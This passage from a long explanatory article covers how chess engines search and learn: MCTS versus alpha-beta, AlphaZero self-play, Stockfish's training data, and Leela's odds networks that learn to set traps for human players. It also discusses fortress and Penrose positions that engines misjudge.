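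Haque and colleagues recorded a similar delay with a winning pawn move. The move's average evaluation jumped at 2,200 visits, when the search had gone deep enough to confirm the win, but Leela didn't play it until 2,700 visits.

MCTS has an advantage when the policy is right, because it can follow a sensible line a long way without searching the alternatives much. Alpha-beta searches more widely and depends less on one network to pick which moves to try. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The engines also differed in their networks and hardware, so the result doesn't settle which search is better.

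Given unlimited time, plain alpha-beta would play perfectly, since it would reach the end of every line. MCTS would also reach perfect play as long as the policy gave every legal move a nonzero probability, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing until the search visits it. These guarantees are of little use for choosing the next move in a real game, where time is limited. If the policy gave the trapping reply a probability of one in a million, the search would first visit it after 10 billion visits to the position, or about 28 hours at 100,000 visits a second.

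Stockfish's pruning makes even the theoretical guarantee less clear. Many of its rules prune less when more depth remains below a position, so Stockfish may skip a line at depth 20 but search it properly at depth 30. Still, there is no fixed depth at which a user could be sure the engine has ruled out every trick.

### How much strength comes from search?

Some engines can play without looking ahead, which lets researchers measure what search adds. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a large neural network to predict Stockfish 16's assessment of every legal move, using positions from 10 million human games. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted assessment. They entered it in a tournament against Stockfish and versions of AlphaZero and Leela, with 400 games between each pair.

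| Engine | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | – | 2935 |

The "value only" programs evaluate each legal move once and pick the best. Adding a search of just 400 visits raised Leela's rating by 440 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 93% against the version without search. AlphaZero gained 478 points. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in training and in the information they have about earlier moves, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

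Stockfish scored 2711 when it had 50 milliseconds for each legal move, 224 points less than when it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time was about the same, but a single search can abandon bad moves early and spend the time on good ones, while separate searches give every move an equal share.

The search-free network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, and people resign lost positions where a program would play on. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more severely than people do. They didn't test which explanation matters most, but the last fits an engine that can't check its moves by searching ahead.

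An engine that plays without search is also easier to exploit by repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added some randomness to their engine's first five moves on Lichess, partly to stop opponents from replaying a win, and they couldn't rule out that persistent opponents would find other weaknesses. A network can beat nearly everyone without search and still lack the protection that search gives Stockfish and Leela.

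More search keeps helping long after an engine has passed human strength, though the gains eventually shrink. In the Stockfish developers' tests, searching to depth 2 instead of 1 gained 170 points, going from 7 to 8 gained 191, and going from 17 to 18 gained only 52. In a separate test, Stockfish played a copy of itself that had one-eighth of the thinking time, and won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. The copy with less time was still missing things that mattered, but only a very strong opponent could punish them.

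### The trick that survives

To beat a modern engine, a trick has to get past both its search and its evaluation. Suppose the trapped bishop fell on ply 60, further than the search could reliably reach. The engine would still refuse the bait if its evaluation marked the bishop down as soon as the pawn shut it in. An engine whose evaluation ignored trapped bishops would also refuse the bait if its search reached the capture.

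A trick works only if the refutation lies beyond the engine's search and the engine misevaluates every position along the way. The error also has to last for several turns, because each turn the engine searches again from a position two plies closer to the refutation. If it detects the problem while it can still give back the pawn it took, the opponent has gained nothing.

Nakamura's win against Rybka met these conditions, because Rybka kept overestimating the locked position until after its pawn break. Today's Stockfish searches much deeper and evaluates such positions better, so a similar trick would need a longer delay and a more persistent misjudgment. Wang and colleagues' adversary found such a trick in Go and beat KataGo even when KataGo searched deeply.

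## What does self-play teach an engine, and what does it leave out?

What an engine's network learned in training largely determines whether it misjudges a position for long enough to fall for a trick. AlphaZero and Leela learn from games they play against themselves. This removes most of the weaknesses that come up in those games, but a weakness that never comes up can remain even after a lot of training.

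### One training cycle

AlphaZero starts with random network weights and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the cycle it then repeats:

1. The network plays a game against itself, with a search of 800 visits before each move.
2. For every position in the game, the program records what share of the visits each legal move received.
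3. When the game ends, the program labels each position with the result for the side to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the recorded shares and its value comes closer to the result. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

The cycle works because a search usually picks better moves than the policy does alone. In the earlier example, a bishop captures a pawn and gets trapped. An early policy might give the capture a high probability because it wins material. The search finds the trap and spends most of its visits on the quiet move instead, so training lowers the capture's probability. Eventually the policy gives the capture almost no probability before the search begins, and the search can use its 800 visits on harder problems.

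AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It won 28 games and lost none in a 100-game match against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship. That version didn't yet have a neural network.

### The loss function

The loss function turns the network's errors into a single number, and training changes the network's weights to make that number smaller. For one position, it is:

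loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result, z, and the value the network predicted, v. If the network predicted 0.4 and the side to move lost, the term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. If it had predicted 0, the term would be 1.

The second term compares the policy with the search. π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, p(a) is the probability that the policy gave it, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose the search gave three legal moves 600, 150 and 50 of its 800 visits. If the policy gave them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the term is 1.41. It falls to its minimum of 0.70 when the policy's probabilities match the search's shares.

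The third term adds up the squares of the network's weights, θ, and multiplies the total by a small constant, c. This discourages extreme weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training games.

Because the first term squares the error, the network does best by predicting the average result. If 1,000 games reach much the same position, and the side to move draws 999 and loses one, the best value is −0.001. That value is the same whether the loss was a fluke or the opponent found a method that wins every time.

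### Where the variety comes from

A network that always played its top choice would keep learning from the same game. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a study of chess under altered rules, notes that AlphaZero's games at a given time limit would be identical without added randomness.

One source is noise in the policy. Before each training search, the program draws a random probability for every legal move and mixes these into the policy with a weight of 25%. It does this only for the current position, not for positions deeper in the search. The random probabilities come from a Dirichlet distribution with its parameter set to 0.3 for chess, which gives most of the noise to a few moves.

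The noise can make the search try a low-probability move much sooner. In the earlier example, the policy gave the trapping reply a probability of 0.001, and the search needed 10,000 visits before trying it once, but a training search has only 800. If the reply gets a tenth of the noise, its probability rises to about 0.026 (0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.1), and the search tries it after about 15 visits. With 35 legal moves, any given move gets at least a tenth of the noise in roughly 8% of searches.

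In training, AlphaZero also varies its play by picking each move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited it, instead of always playing the most visited one. Even if the value network doesn't recognise the trap, the trapping reply in this example gets about seven of the 800 visits, so the engine plays it just under 1% of the time. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) retrained AlphaZero with this sampling only for the first 30 moves of each game. This gives less variety in long manoeuvres late in a game, like the ones Nakamura used against Rybka.

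Varied openings help too. AlphaZero's training games all begin from the normal starting position, but they soon diverge because the moves are sampled. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero frequently played each of the 12 most popular human openings during training. Developers can also start games from other positions, as they do when training an engine for handicap games.

Random variety in self-play is much more likely to produce short tricks than long ones. Suppose a trick needs several moves that the engine rates as bad, each of which it plays 1% of the time. If every training game offered one chance to begin the trick, a three-move trick would appear about 44 times in 44 million games. A five-move trick would have less than a 1% chance of appearing even once. A trick is much more likely to appear if its first moves bring some benefit that the network can detect, since training will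 then make those moves more common.

### Which tricks disappear

When a trick wins in training, the search gives its moves more visits, the policy copies the search, and the trick turns up in more games. But the same network also plays the losing side, so it learns that the positions leading into the trick are bad for that side and starts to avoid them. By the end of training, few tricks that the engine can easily find for itself should still work.

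Training doesn't correct a weakness that neither side ever punishes. For example, Black may have a slow winning plan in a blocked position. If both sides just move their pieces back and forth until they draw, the network learns that the position is level, and every further game like this reinforces the mistake.

The search uses the same network to suggest moves for both sides, so it isn't an independent check. If the policy overlooks Black's plan when playing Black, it also overlooks it when playing White and searching Black's replies. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation errors tend to cancel out because its search averages over many positions. Averaging helps when the errors differ from one position to the next, but if the network overrates White in every position with those blocked pawns, the average will also be too high. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups of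 stones in Go looks like a similar case of missing training data.

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether missing experience explains such errors in chess. They collected fortresses and other positions that people had chosen to fool engines, including some composed by the physicist Roger Penrose. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4% of them, even with a million visits per position. After they trained it again and let self-play games begin from those positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96%.

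Practice also helped with new positions of the same kind. When the researchers trained AlphaZero on part of the set and tested it on the rest, it solved 88%. But when they trained it on one of Penrose's positions and tested it on another, its success rate was only 12%. AlphaZero's network also receives the fifty-move count, which is the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. AlphaZero solved the whole set only after the researchers altered that count in the training positions.

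These tests used a smaller, weaker version of AlphaZero, and they don't show that an opponent could force any of these positions on the engine in a normal game. They do show that a network of this type can learn to handle positions it used to get wrong if those positions are added to its training games.

### Does self-play converge?

In theory, one form of self-play removes every weakness. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new player is the best possible response to the average of all the earlier ones, meaning an opponent who picks one of them at random before each game. Julia Robinson proved that in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, including chess, the average of all the players gets closer and closer to unexploitable play as the process continues.

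Rock-paper-scissors shows why the averaging matters. If each new player only has to beat the latest one, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock, with no overall progress. Under fictitious play, the new players still switch between the three moves, but each move's share of the whole history approaches one third, and no opponent can exploit a player who mixes the moves equally.

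AlphaZero falls short of this ideal in two ways. First, it plays against its latest network instead of an average of all its past ones. It does store older games, but in Zahavy and colleagues' version the store held at most a million positions, so old games soon dropped out. The network could therefore lose the ability to counter a trick that had stopped appearing. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a partial safeguard that AlphaZero dropped. A new network took over the training games only if it beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55%.

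The other, more serious shortfall is that AlphaZero improves in small steps, while fictitious play needs the best possible response each time. Computing an exact best response would reveal any winning trick, however long or strange, but nobody can do that for chess.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* when playing the latest copy is good enough. Self-play assumes that a player who beats the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones. This is true if the players' ratings alone decide their results. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a part that follows ratings and a part made up of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Self-play can fail when the cyclic part is large.

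Suppose three engines never draw, and on skill alone A would win 60% of its games against B, B would win 60% against C, and A would win 70% against C. If a cyclic advantage adds 5 percentage points to A's winning rate against B, B's against C, and C's against A, then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C 65% of the time, so the ranking survives. If the advantage is 30 points instead, A wins 90% against B and B wins 90% against C, but C wins 60% against A.

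A cycle can also stay hidden because one of its members is missing. Someone who had only seen rock play paper would conclude that paper was better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it is always possible that a player who looks inferior belongs to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

### Training against a population

One way to guard against cycles is to train against many different players. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes a common method for this, policy space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO keeps a pool of players and chooses a mixture of them as the opponent. It then trains a new player to do as well as possible against that mixture, adds the new player to the pool, and repeats.

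Balduzzi and colleagues tested two versions of PSRO on games in which players divide limited resources between several contests. Both did far better than plain self-play, but cycles dominate those games, so they are a favourable case for the method.

Chess may need much less variety in training opponents. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* uses a simplified model that sorts players into layers, where everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. Once the training population includes a whole layer, any newcomer that beats all of its members must come from a higher layer. The layers get smaller towards the top, so stronger players need fewer training partners, and an engine near the top might need only a single copy of itself.

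The researchers tested this in small games such as tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board, with about 1,000 players per game. Training with small populations cycled without making lasting progress. Once the population was above a certain size, training reached the strongest players in almost every experiment.

The paper also proves that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 players, but this has little to do with strong play. The players in the proof use their opening moves to signal their identity numbers, then look up the assigned winner in a table fixed in advance, and the other player loses on purpose.

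The cycle between KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs fits the layered model badly. All three would have to share one layer, which would stretch from below amateur level to far above the best humans. The experiments on small games were unlikely to find a cycle like this, because their players were mostly ordinary search programs with different depths and random seeds, and none had trained to beat a particular opponent.

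### A team of AlphaZeros

Zahavy and colleagues applied population training to chess itself, training ten AlphaZero players that shared a single network. A label in the network's input identified the current player. Nine players earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, while the tenth played only to win. The players developed different habits. One often put its king's bishop on g2, and another castled later than the rest.

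The player that trained only to win beat ordinary AlphaZero by 30 Elo points in games with 400 visits per move. Choosing the best team member for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, although that choice relied on results from other games with the same opening against the same opponent. On 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had found hard for engines, the team's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of the player that trained only to win, even with 100 million visits per position.

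The researchers compared six schemes for choosing opponents in training, including pure self-play, fictitious play and several forms of PSRO, and none consistently did best. They suggest that chess may be transitive enough for the choice not to matter.

This is only weak evidence that plain self-play protects a chess engine from exploits. The researchers compared the schemes by how many puzzles the resulting players solved, and didn't train an adversary against any of those players. Two schemes could produce players that solve equally many puzzles but differ a lot in how easily they can be exploited.

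The team's members also often chose the same moves, especially when they searched longer. In 3,233 standard openings, they chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with a search of 400 visits, and 1.65 with 100,000. Their training rewarded different styles of good chess, whereas the program that beat KataGo played Go badly against everyone else.

### Stockfish learns from scored positions

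Stockfish's network learns to predict the scores attached to a large collection of positions. Many of these scores come from Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish had started using a network trained on Leela's data, which anyone can use under an open licence. In the forum thread *NNUE training set generation*, the engine developer Connor McMonigle says that Leela supplied the scores for most of the positions behind Stockfish 14. The rest came from games that Stockfish played against itself at a fixed search depth, starting from random openings. Leela's data has remained an important source since.

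Stockfish can therefore inherit some of Leela's mistakes. Its network gets few examples of the types of position that never appear in Leela's games, and it learns the wrong score for positions that Leela scores wrongly. But a trick that beats Leela won't necessarily beat Stockfish, which searches far more positions and may find the refutation.

Stockfish's developers can also correct a problem by hand, but only after somebody notices it. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, one such correction shrinks the evaluation towards zero as a draw under the fifty-move rule gets closer. With this correction, Rybka's false advantage against Nakamura would have faded as the players shuffled their pieces, although a pawn move would have restored it.

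### What match testing can detect

New Stockfish networks go through the same kind of test matches as changes to the search. Volunteers upload their networks to Fishtest, the project's testing system, and the developers release the ones that test well.

These tests are good at finding common weaknesses and almost useless for rare ones. Suppose a weakness turns a draw into a loss in one game in 100,000. Each of those losses costs half a point, so the average cost is:

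0.5 / 100,000 = 0.000005 points per game

Between equal players, one Elo point is worth about 0.00144 points per game, so this weakness costs about 0.0035 Elo.

The table shows how many games are needed for the drop in score caused by a weakness to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. The calculation assumes that half of all games are draws and that the two sides split the rest almost equally.

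| The weakness costs half a point in | Elo cost | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 100 | 3.5 | 20,000 |
| 1 game in 1,000 | 0.35 | 2 million |
| 1 game in 10,000 | 0.035 | 200 million |
| 1 game in 100,000 | 0.0035 | 20 billion |

Under the same assumptions, a 50,000-game match has a standard error of about 1.1 Elo, roughly 300 times the rating loss from the rarest weakness in the table. That weakness also has about a 60% chance of never appearing in the match. Zahavy and colleagues played each of their 74 openings 500 times with each colour, and their results still had a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, or about 2.4 Elo.

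A fix would be just as hard to justify by match results. If it added 0.0035 Elo, it would look like no change. If it also slowed the engine enough to lose 0.01 Elo, the engine would be slightly weaker on average, even though it no longer had a weakness that an opponent might learn to exploit.

Self-play training is more likely to expose the problem. If the weakness lost AlphaZero one game in 100,000, it would come up about 440 times in 44 million training games, and the network could learn from each loss. But this assumes that the other side finds the winning moves. If it never does, the weakness causes no losses in training or in test matches.

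A weakness that rarely comes up otherwise still matters if an opponent can steer the game towards it. If they can reach it every time, the engine loses half a point in every game, 100,000 times what it lost on average in the test.

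## Can an engine learn to set traps for humans?

An engine can learn to set traps for people if its training includes opponents who fall for them. Ordinary self-play doesn't include such opponents, because the same strong network plays both sides. The best evidence comes from games at odds, where the stronger side starts without a pawn or piece. An engine that starts a queen down can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, so its results depend on how well it provokes them.

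### Why an ordinary engine plays badly a piece down

Suppose an engine is a rook down and has two possible moves. One keeps the position quiet, and the other sets a trap with only one good reply. The table uses made-up numbers to show the engine's expected score, counting a win as 1.

| Move | Score after the best reply | Chance a human finds it | Score after a mistake | Average against the human |
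|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.03 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Trap | 0.01 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.29 |

An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so it plays the quiet move, which scores 0.03, over the trap, which scores 0.01. Against this human, the trap would score about seven times as much as the quiet move.

*GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) discusses a similar choice in an odds game. Black could either give up a rook or make a king move that allowed a forced mate. An engine that assumes perfect play gives up the rook, since being mated is worse. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Rybka and now helps run the versions of Leela that give odds, preferred the king move. He argued that giving up the rook was like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate, which began with a sacrifice.

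An ordinary engine also has no particular reason to avoid exchanges, which help the side with more material. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, so an engine without one starts with 30 points against the human's 39. If both sides trade all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 18 against 27. The human's lead grows from 30% to 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to make threats with.

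In 2023, an amateur who estimated their own strength at about 1100 Elo used this approach against Stockfish 14 on Lichess, where the engine had one second per move. In a game without odds, the Elo formula gives such a player an expected score of less than one in a million. With an extra queen, they won nine games out of ten by playing safely and trading pieces. With two extra bishops, they won two of their first four games.

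An extra rook helped far less. The amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. By the usual count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material. With only an extra knight, the amateur lost every game. These are one person's casual games, so the win rates are rough, but they show that an ordinary engine can have no real chance when it is a queen down, even against a weak player.

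### Rybka and Komodo against grandmasters

Engines of the 2000s could give grandmasters about a pawn and still compete. On 28 July 2008, Rybka 3 played four games against Roman Dzindzichashvili, who had once been in the world's top ten. Rybka played Black without its f7 pawn in every game, and each player had 30 minutes plus 20 seconds per move. Rybka won one game and drew three (Kaufman, 2008, *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match*). Dzindzichashvili had a winning position in the third game, but Rybka blocked the position, and he offered a draw when he was short of time and couldn't see how to proceed.

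That September, Vadim Milov, ranked 28th in the world, beat Rybka 4½–3½ at a time control of 90+30. The odds explain his win. He had White in both games without material odds and scored only a draw and a loss. He scored 1½ out of 2 with an extra f-pawn, and 2½ out of 4 when Rybka gave up a rook for one of his knights.

According to ChessBase, Rybka often closed the position when it was behind, to make a draw more likely. In one of the games where Milov had an extra pawn, the position became locked early. Milov built up an attack on Rybka's king while Rybka made waiting moves until it was too late to respond. Closing the position may be reasonable against a perfect opponent, but it gave Milov the kind of game that people had long sought against computers.

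A knight was too large a handicap for the engine Komodo against grandmasters. David Smerdon of Australia beat it 5–1 at knight odds in 2020. A later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters at 15+10.

### Training on human mistakes

The first odds versions of Leela used ordinary networks with contempt, the setting that allows for a weaker opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), their play deteriorated quickly as more pieces were missing, and missing bishops caused particular trouble. The networks seemed to evaluate the position as if the bishops were still there, and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created. This would be expected of networks trained on hardly any such positions.

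The developers then trained networks specifically for odds. In the forum thread Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, describe the process:

1. They start from an existing strong Leela network.
2. A Leela network plays games with a piece missing against a network trained to play like a human.
3. The two never swap sides, so the side with the missing piece is always the strong player.
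4. The new network trains on these games, usually between 100,000 and 500,000 of them.

The human-like opponent doesn't learn from the games, so it keeps falling for traps that a self-play partner would soon learn to avoid. The odds network learns from the results of these games, so it comes to rate a position highly if people tend to make mistakes there, even when the position is lost against perfect play.

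Mcgowan explains that the policy also changes, because the network learns strong play for one side and human play for the other. When the search considers the opponent's replies, it gives most of its visits to moves that people would play. A refutation that people rarely find gets few visits, so the search rates the trap highly for longer.

The queen-odds network learned to play only White. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of its 3+2 blitz games from March and April 2025. An opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2767 to break even when the engine had White, but only 2607 when it had Black. Part of that 160-point gap comes from moving first, which Kaufman had valued at about 50 points in ordinary chess. The rest probably comes from training the network only as White.

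### A search that leaves the opponent imperfect

Even with such a network, a long search eventually finds the refutation and abandons the trap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to prevent this. The engine searches its own moves normally. In each position where the opponent is to move, it searches normally for a fixed number of visits, then freezes each reply's share of those visits. It divides all later visits to that position in the same proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

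Say the limit is 40 visits, the figure Kaufman gives for queen odds. A trap has a natural reply worth +0.5 to the engine and a refutation worth −0.9. If the natural reply gets 36 of the first 40 visits, the trap's average settles at about:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.36

An ordinary search would keep moving visits to the refutation, and the average would fall towards −0.9. With the shares frozen, extra search improves the engine's own moves without strengthening its imagined opponent.

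Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Visits per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen shares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary search got worse between 800 and 20,000 visits. More calculation usually makes an engine stronger, but here it made the engine less likely to play moves that would have worked. This is why the developers had been capping the search at about 800 visits for queen odds and 20,000 for knight odds. The exact percentages could differ against another opponent, but Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 Elo against people online.

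The resulting play looks strange. A Lichess article, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although an opponent of equal strength would probably have punished the retreat. Leela also chooses pawn structures that people rarely meet, so they can't rely on experience. Both choices make sense against an opponent who has more material and wants to simplify.

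### Results against masters

Leela's first specialised network did far better at knight odds than Komodo Dragon had. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match at 15+10 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

Nakamura, who had beaten Rybka with a blockade in 2008, played three matches against the odds versions in 2025. He drew a bullet match at queen odds and lost a 3+2 blitz match at knight odds 14–2. He then tried rook odds at 3+2, with White in 8 of the 14 games, and lost 9½–4½. Kaufman recalls in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

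In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, mostly at 3+0. He then allowed 3+1, and it still took several days before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won 20–14. The next best score was 25–32, by international master Felix Xie.

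Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, objected that blitz results prove little because people make silly mistakes at that speed. Replying in *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) accepted that the engine's performance rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. He said long games were harder to arrange because titled players wanted more money for them and cheating was harder to detect.

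The best evidence on slow games comes from a tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games at rook odds and 90+30, against players with an average FIDE rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Those results correspond to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 at the same odds in 3+2 games against grandmasters from the world's top 50.

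Extra time therefore lowers Leela's rating by about 600 points at rook odds, but it still beat a field of strong club players and masters. Most of its wins came from complicated tactics that masters can usually work out given enough time. No human won with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's scale, which grades moves with Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when giving rook odds and 2600 when giving knight odds. The knight-odds estimate is less certain because the event included only two games at those odds. Leela won both, including one against the event's top-rated player, an international master.

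### What does the engine give up?

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares Leela's approach to rock-paper-scissors, where mixing the three moves equally guarantees breaking even on average. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each. Always playing paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game if a win counts +1 and a loss −1. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time, leaving the player with −1 per game instead of the 0 that equal mixing guarantees.

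An engine that starts a queen down risks less by setting traps, because it loses to perfect play whatever it does. Its score against the best possible opponent is always 0, so its exploitability is zero on the strict definition. But a bad trap can still make it easier for the human to find the win.

The risk becomes real once the human has made enough mistakes to level the game, because a bad move can then turn a draw into a loss. In one of Joshi's examples, the engine played itself without odds, with a limit of only five visits before the shares froze. The position was about level, and a normal search would have moved a rook, but the modified search pushed a pawn. The network rated the new position at 0.004, but its true value was about −0.82, close to a loss. Joshi counts this as an advantage for training, since the network can learn from the mistake, but in a match the move would be a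 blunder.

One player noticed that the queen-odds version occasionally made one-move mistakes, and Kaufman thought the 40-visit limit was the likely cause. Mcgowan says the developers now give part of the search to normal calculation, which prevents most of these mistakes. They also made the engine search more once its position is no longer lost.

People have beaten the odds versions with unusual play, but nobody appears to have published a reliable method. In the same thread as Kaufman, Restrepo (2025), an anti-computer player, posted two one-minute wins at queen odds in which Leela, playing Black, put a bishop where he could simply take it. Two selected wins don't give a success rate. Another amateur, ArnieChipmunk, needed almost 100 attempts to beat the rook-odds version with Black. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes only one win with an opening line about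 250 years old, so it doesn't show that the line works repeatedly.

Xiong may have benefited from learning the engine's habits. He had a losing score on his first day, and said that his many earlier bullet games against the queen-odds version had helped. He was also one of the strongest blitz players to try, so his result doesn't show how much knowing the engine helped him beyond his ordinary skill.

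The clearest weakness that players can exploit repeatedly only gets them draws. Players in the 2026 challenge found that Leela would usually allow a draw by repetition while it was far behind. The masters who scored under 14% at the start could have more than tripled their score by drawing every game, although that wouldn't have won them the prize.

A proper test would be to train a program to beat one of the odds versions, as Wang and colleagues trained one to beat KataGo, but there is no sign that anyone has tried. The queen-odds network can be downloaded, so an attacker could practise against a copy, but as of April 2025 the developers were keeping the network for knight and rook odds private.

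## Which positions do today's engines still misjudge?

Today's engines still misjudge some positions badly, even after a long search. In most known cases, one side has extra material that it can't use because the pawns are locked, a piece is trapped or the defender has a fortress. Chess composers have also built positions where the winning plan takes so long to prepare that an engine may never find it.

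Published examples go out of date quickly as engines improve. *PAWN* (2026), a study of how much each piece is worth, puts the first version of Stockfish at 2747 Elo and Stockfish 18 at 3692. Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* describes a game in which Kasparov resigned to Deep Blue although he could have forced a draw by endless checks. Deep Blue missed the draw too, but engines from the time of Stockfish 13, when Copeland was writing, found it immediately.

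### The Penrose position

In 2017, the physicist Roger Penrose published a position that engines scored as hopeless for White, although almost any human player could hold the draw. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but locked pawns keep the queen and rooks from moving. All three bishops move on dark squares, while White's king and pawns stand on light ones, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another.

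Friedel (2017) confirmed in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* that engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead. Their evaluations counted the trapped pieces at close to full value. The search couldn't correct this because a draw under the fifty-move rule was 100 plies away and Black's bishops had many possible moves each turn.

The same engines still played White's side perfectly. White's main alternative to a king move is to capture one of the rooks, which releases Black's other pieces and loses. The engines only have to rank the king moves above the captures, which they can do even while scoring all of these moves as lost.

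Friedel contrasts this with a position where the error does matter. White is far behind in material and has to sacrifice a bishop with check, then push five pawns in turn, the first four also with check. The pawns then block the whole board, which draws the game. The line is only 11 plies long, so an engine can easily search to the end. But it scores the final position as lost, with White down another bishop, so it chooses a different move and loses.

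A wrong score is harmless if it affects all the important moves equally. The engine loses points when the right move leads to a position it misjudges and a worse move leads to one it judges correctly.

Zahavy and colleagues tested Stockfish on variations of the Penrose position. Stockfish did better when there were fewer lines to calculate, but it failed to recognise one draw in which Black had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and several extra pawns. They suggest that engines may misjudge a position once the extra material passes some threshold.

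Nobody seems to have published a test of the original position with a current version of Stockfish or Leela. Stockfish now shrinks its evaluation as the fifty-move draw approaches, so its score should at least drift towards zero as White's king moves back and forth.

### Fortresses

Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, composed a study that shows why fortresses are hard for engines to find. White has a rook and seven pawns against a rook, a knight, a bishop and six pawns. White's rook can take either the undefended bishop or the defended knight.

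Taking the knight draws, even though it loses White the rook and leaves White seven points behind by the usual count. White then pushes a pawn to g3, which locks the kingside, and brings the king over to guard the h-file, the only open file on the board, so Black cannot break through. Taking the bishop leaves White only two points behind, but Black then gives up a pawn to open the kingside and, according to Illescas's analysis, gets the advantage.

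An engine that relies on material would therefore choose the losing move. In 2017, readers of Friedel's article reported that results varied by engine. Chiron, an Italian program, immediately took the knight and scored the position 0.00, while a phone version of Stockfish put Black 3.5 pawns ahead before the first move.

Stockfish has made the same kind of error in tournament play. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game from Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship in which Leula was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress. Stockfish scored one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Stockfish's score stayed above +3, roughly a 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw.

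Because of this error, Stockfish drew a game from a winning position. It allowed Leela to reach the fortress, presumably because it evaluated the fortress as winning too.

A neural network that Monroe and Chalmers trained for Leela did much better in this position, even without search. It gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its policy on the only move that held the fortress. But this is a single position that they chose to highlight their network's strengths, so it doesn't show that Leela handles fortresses well in general.

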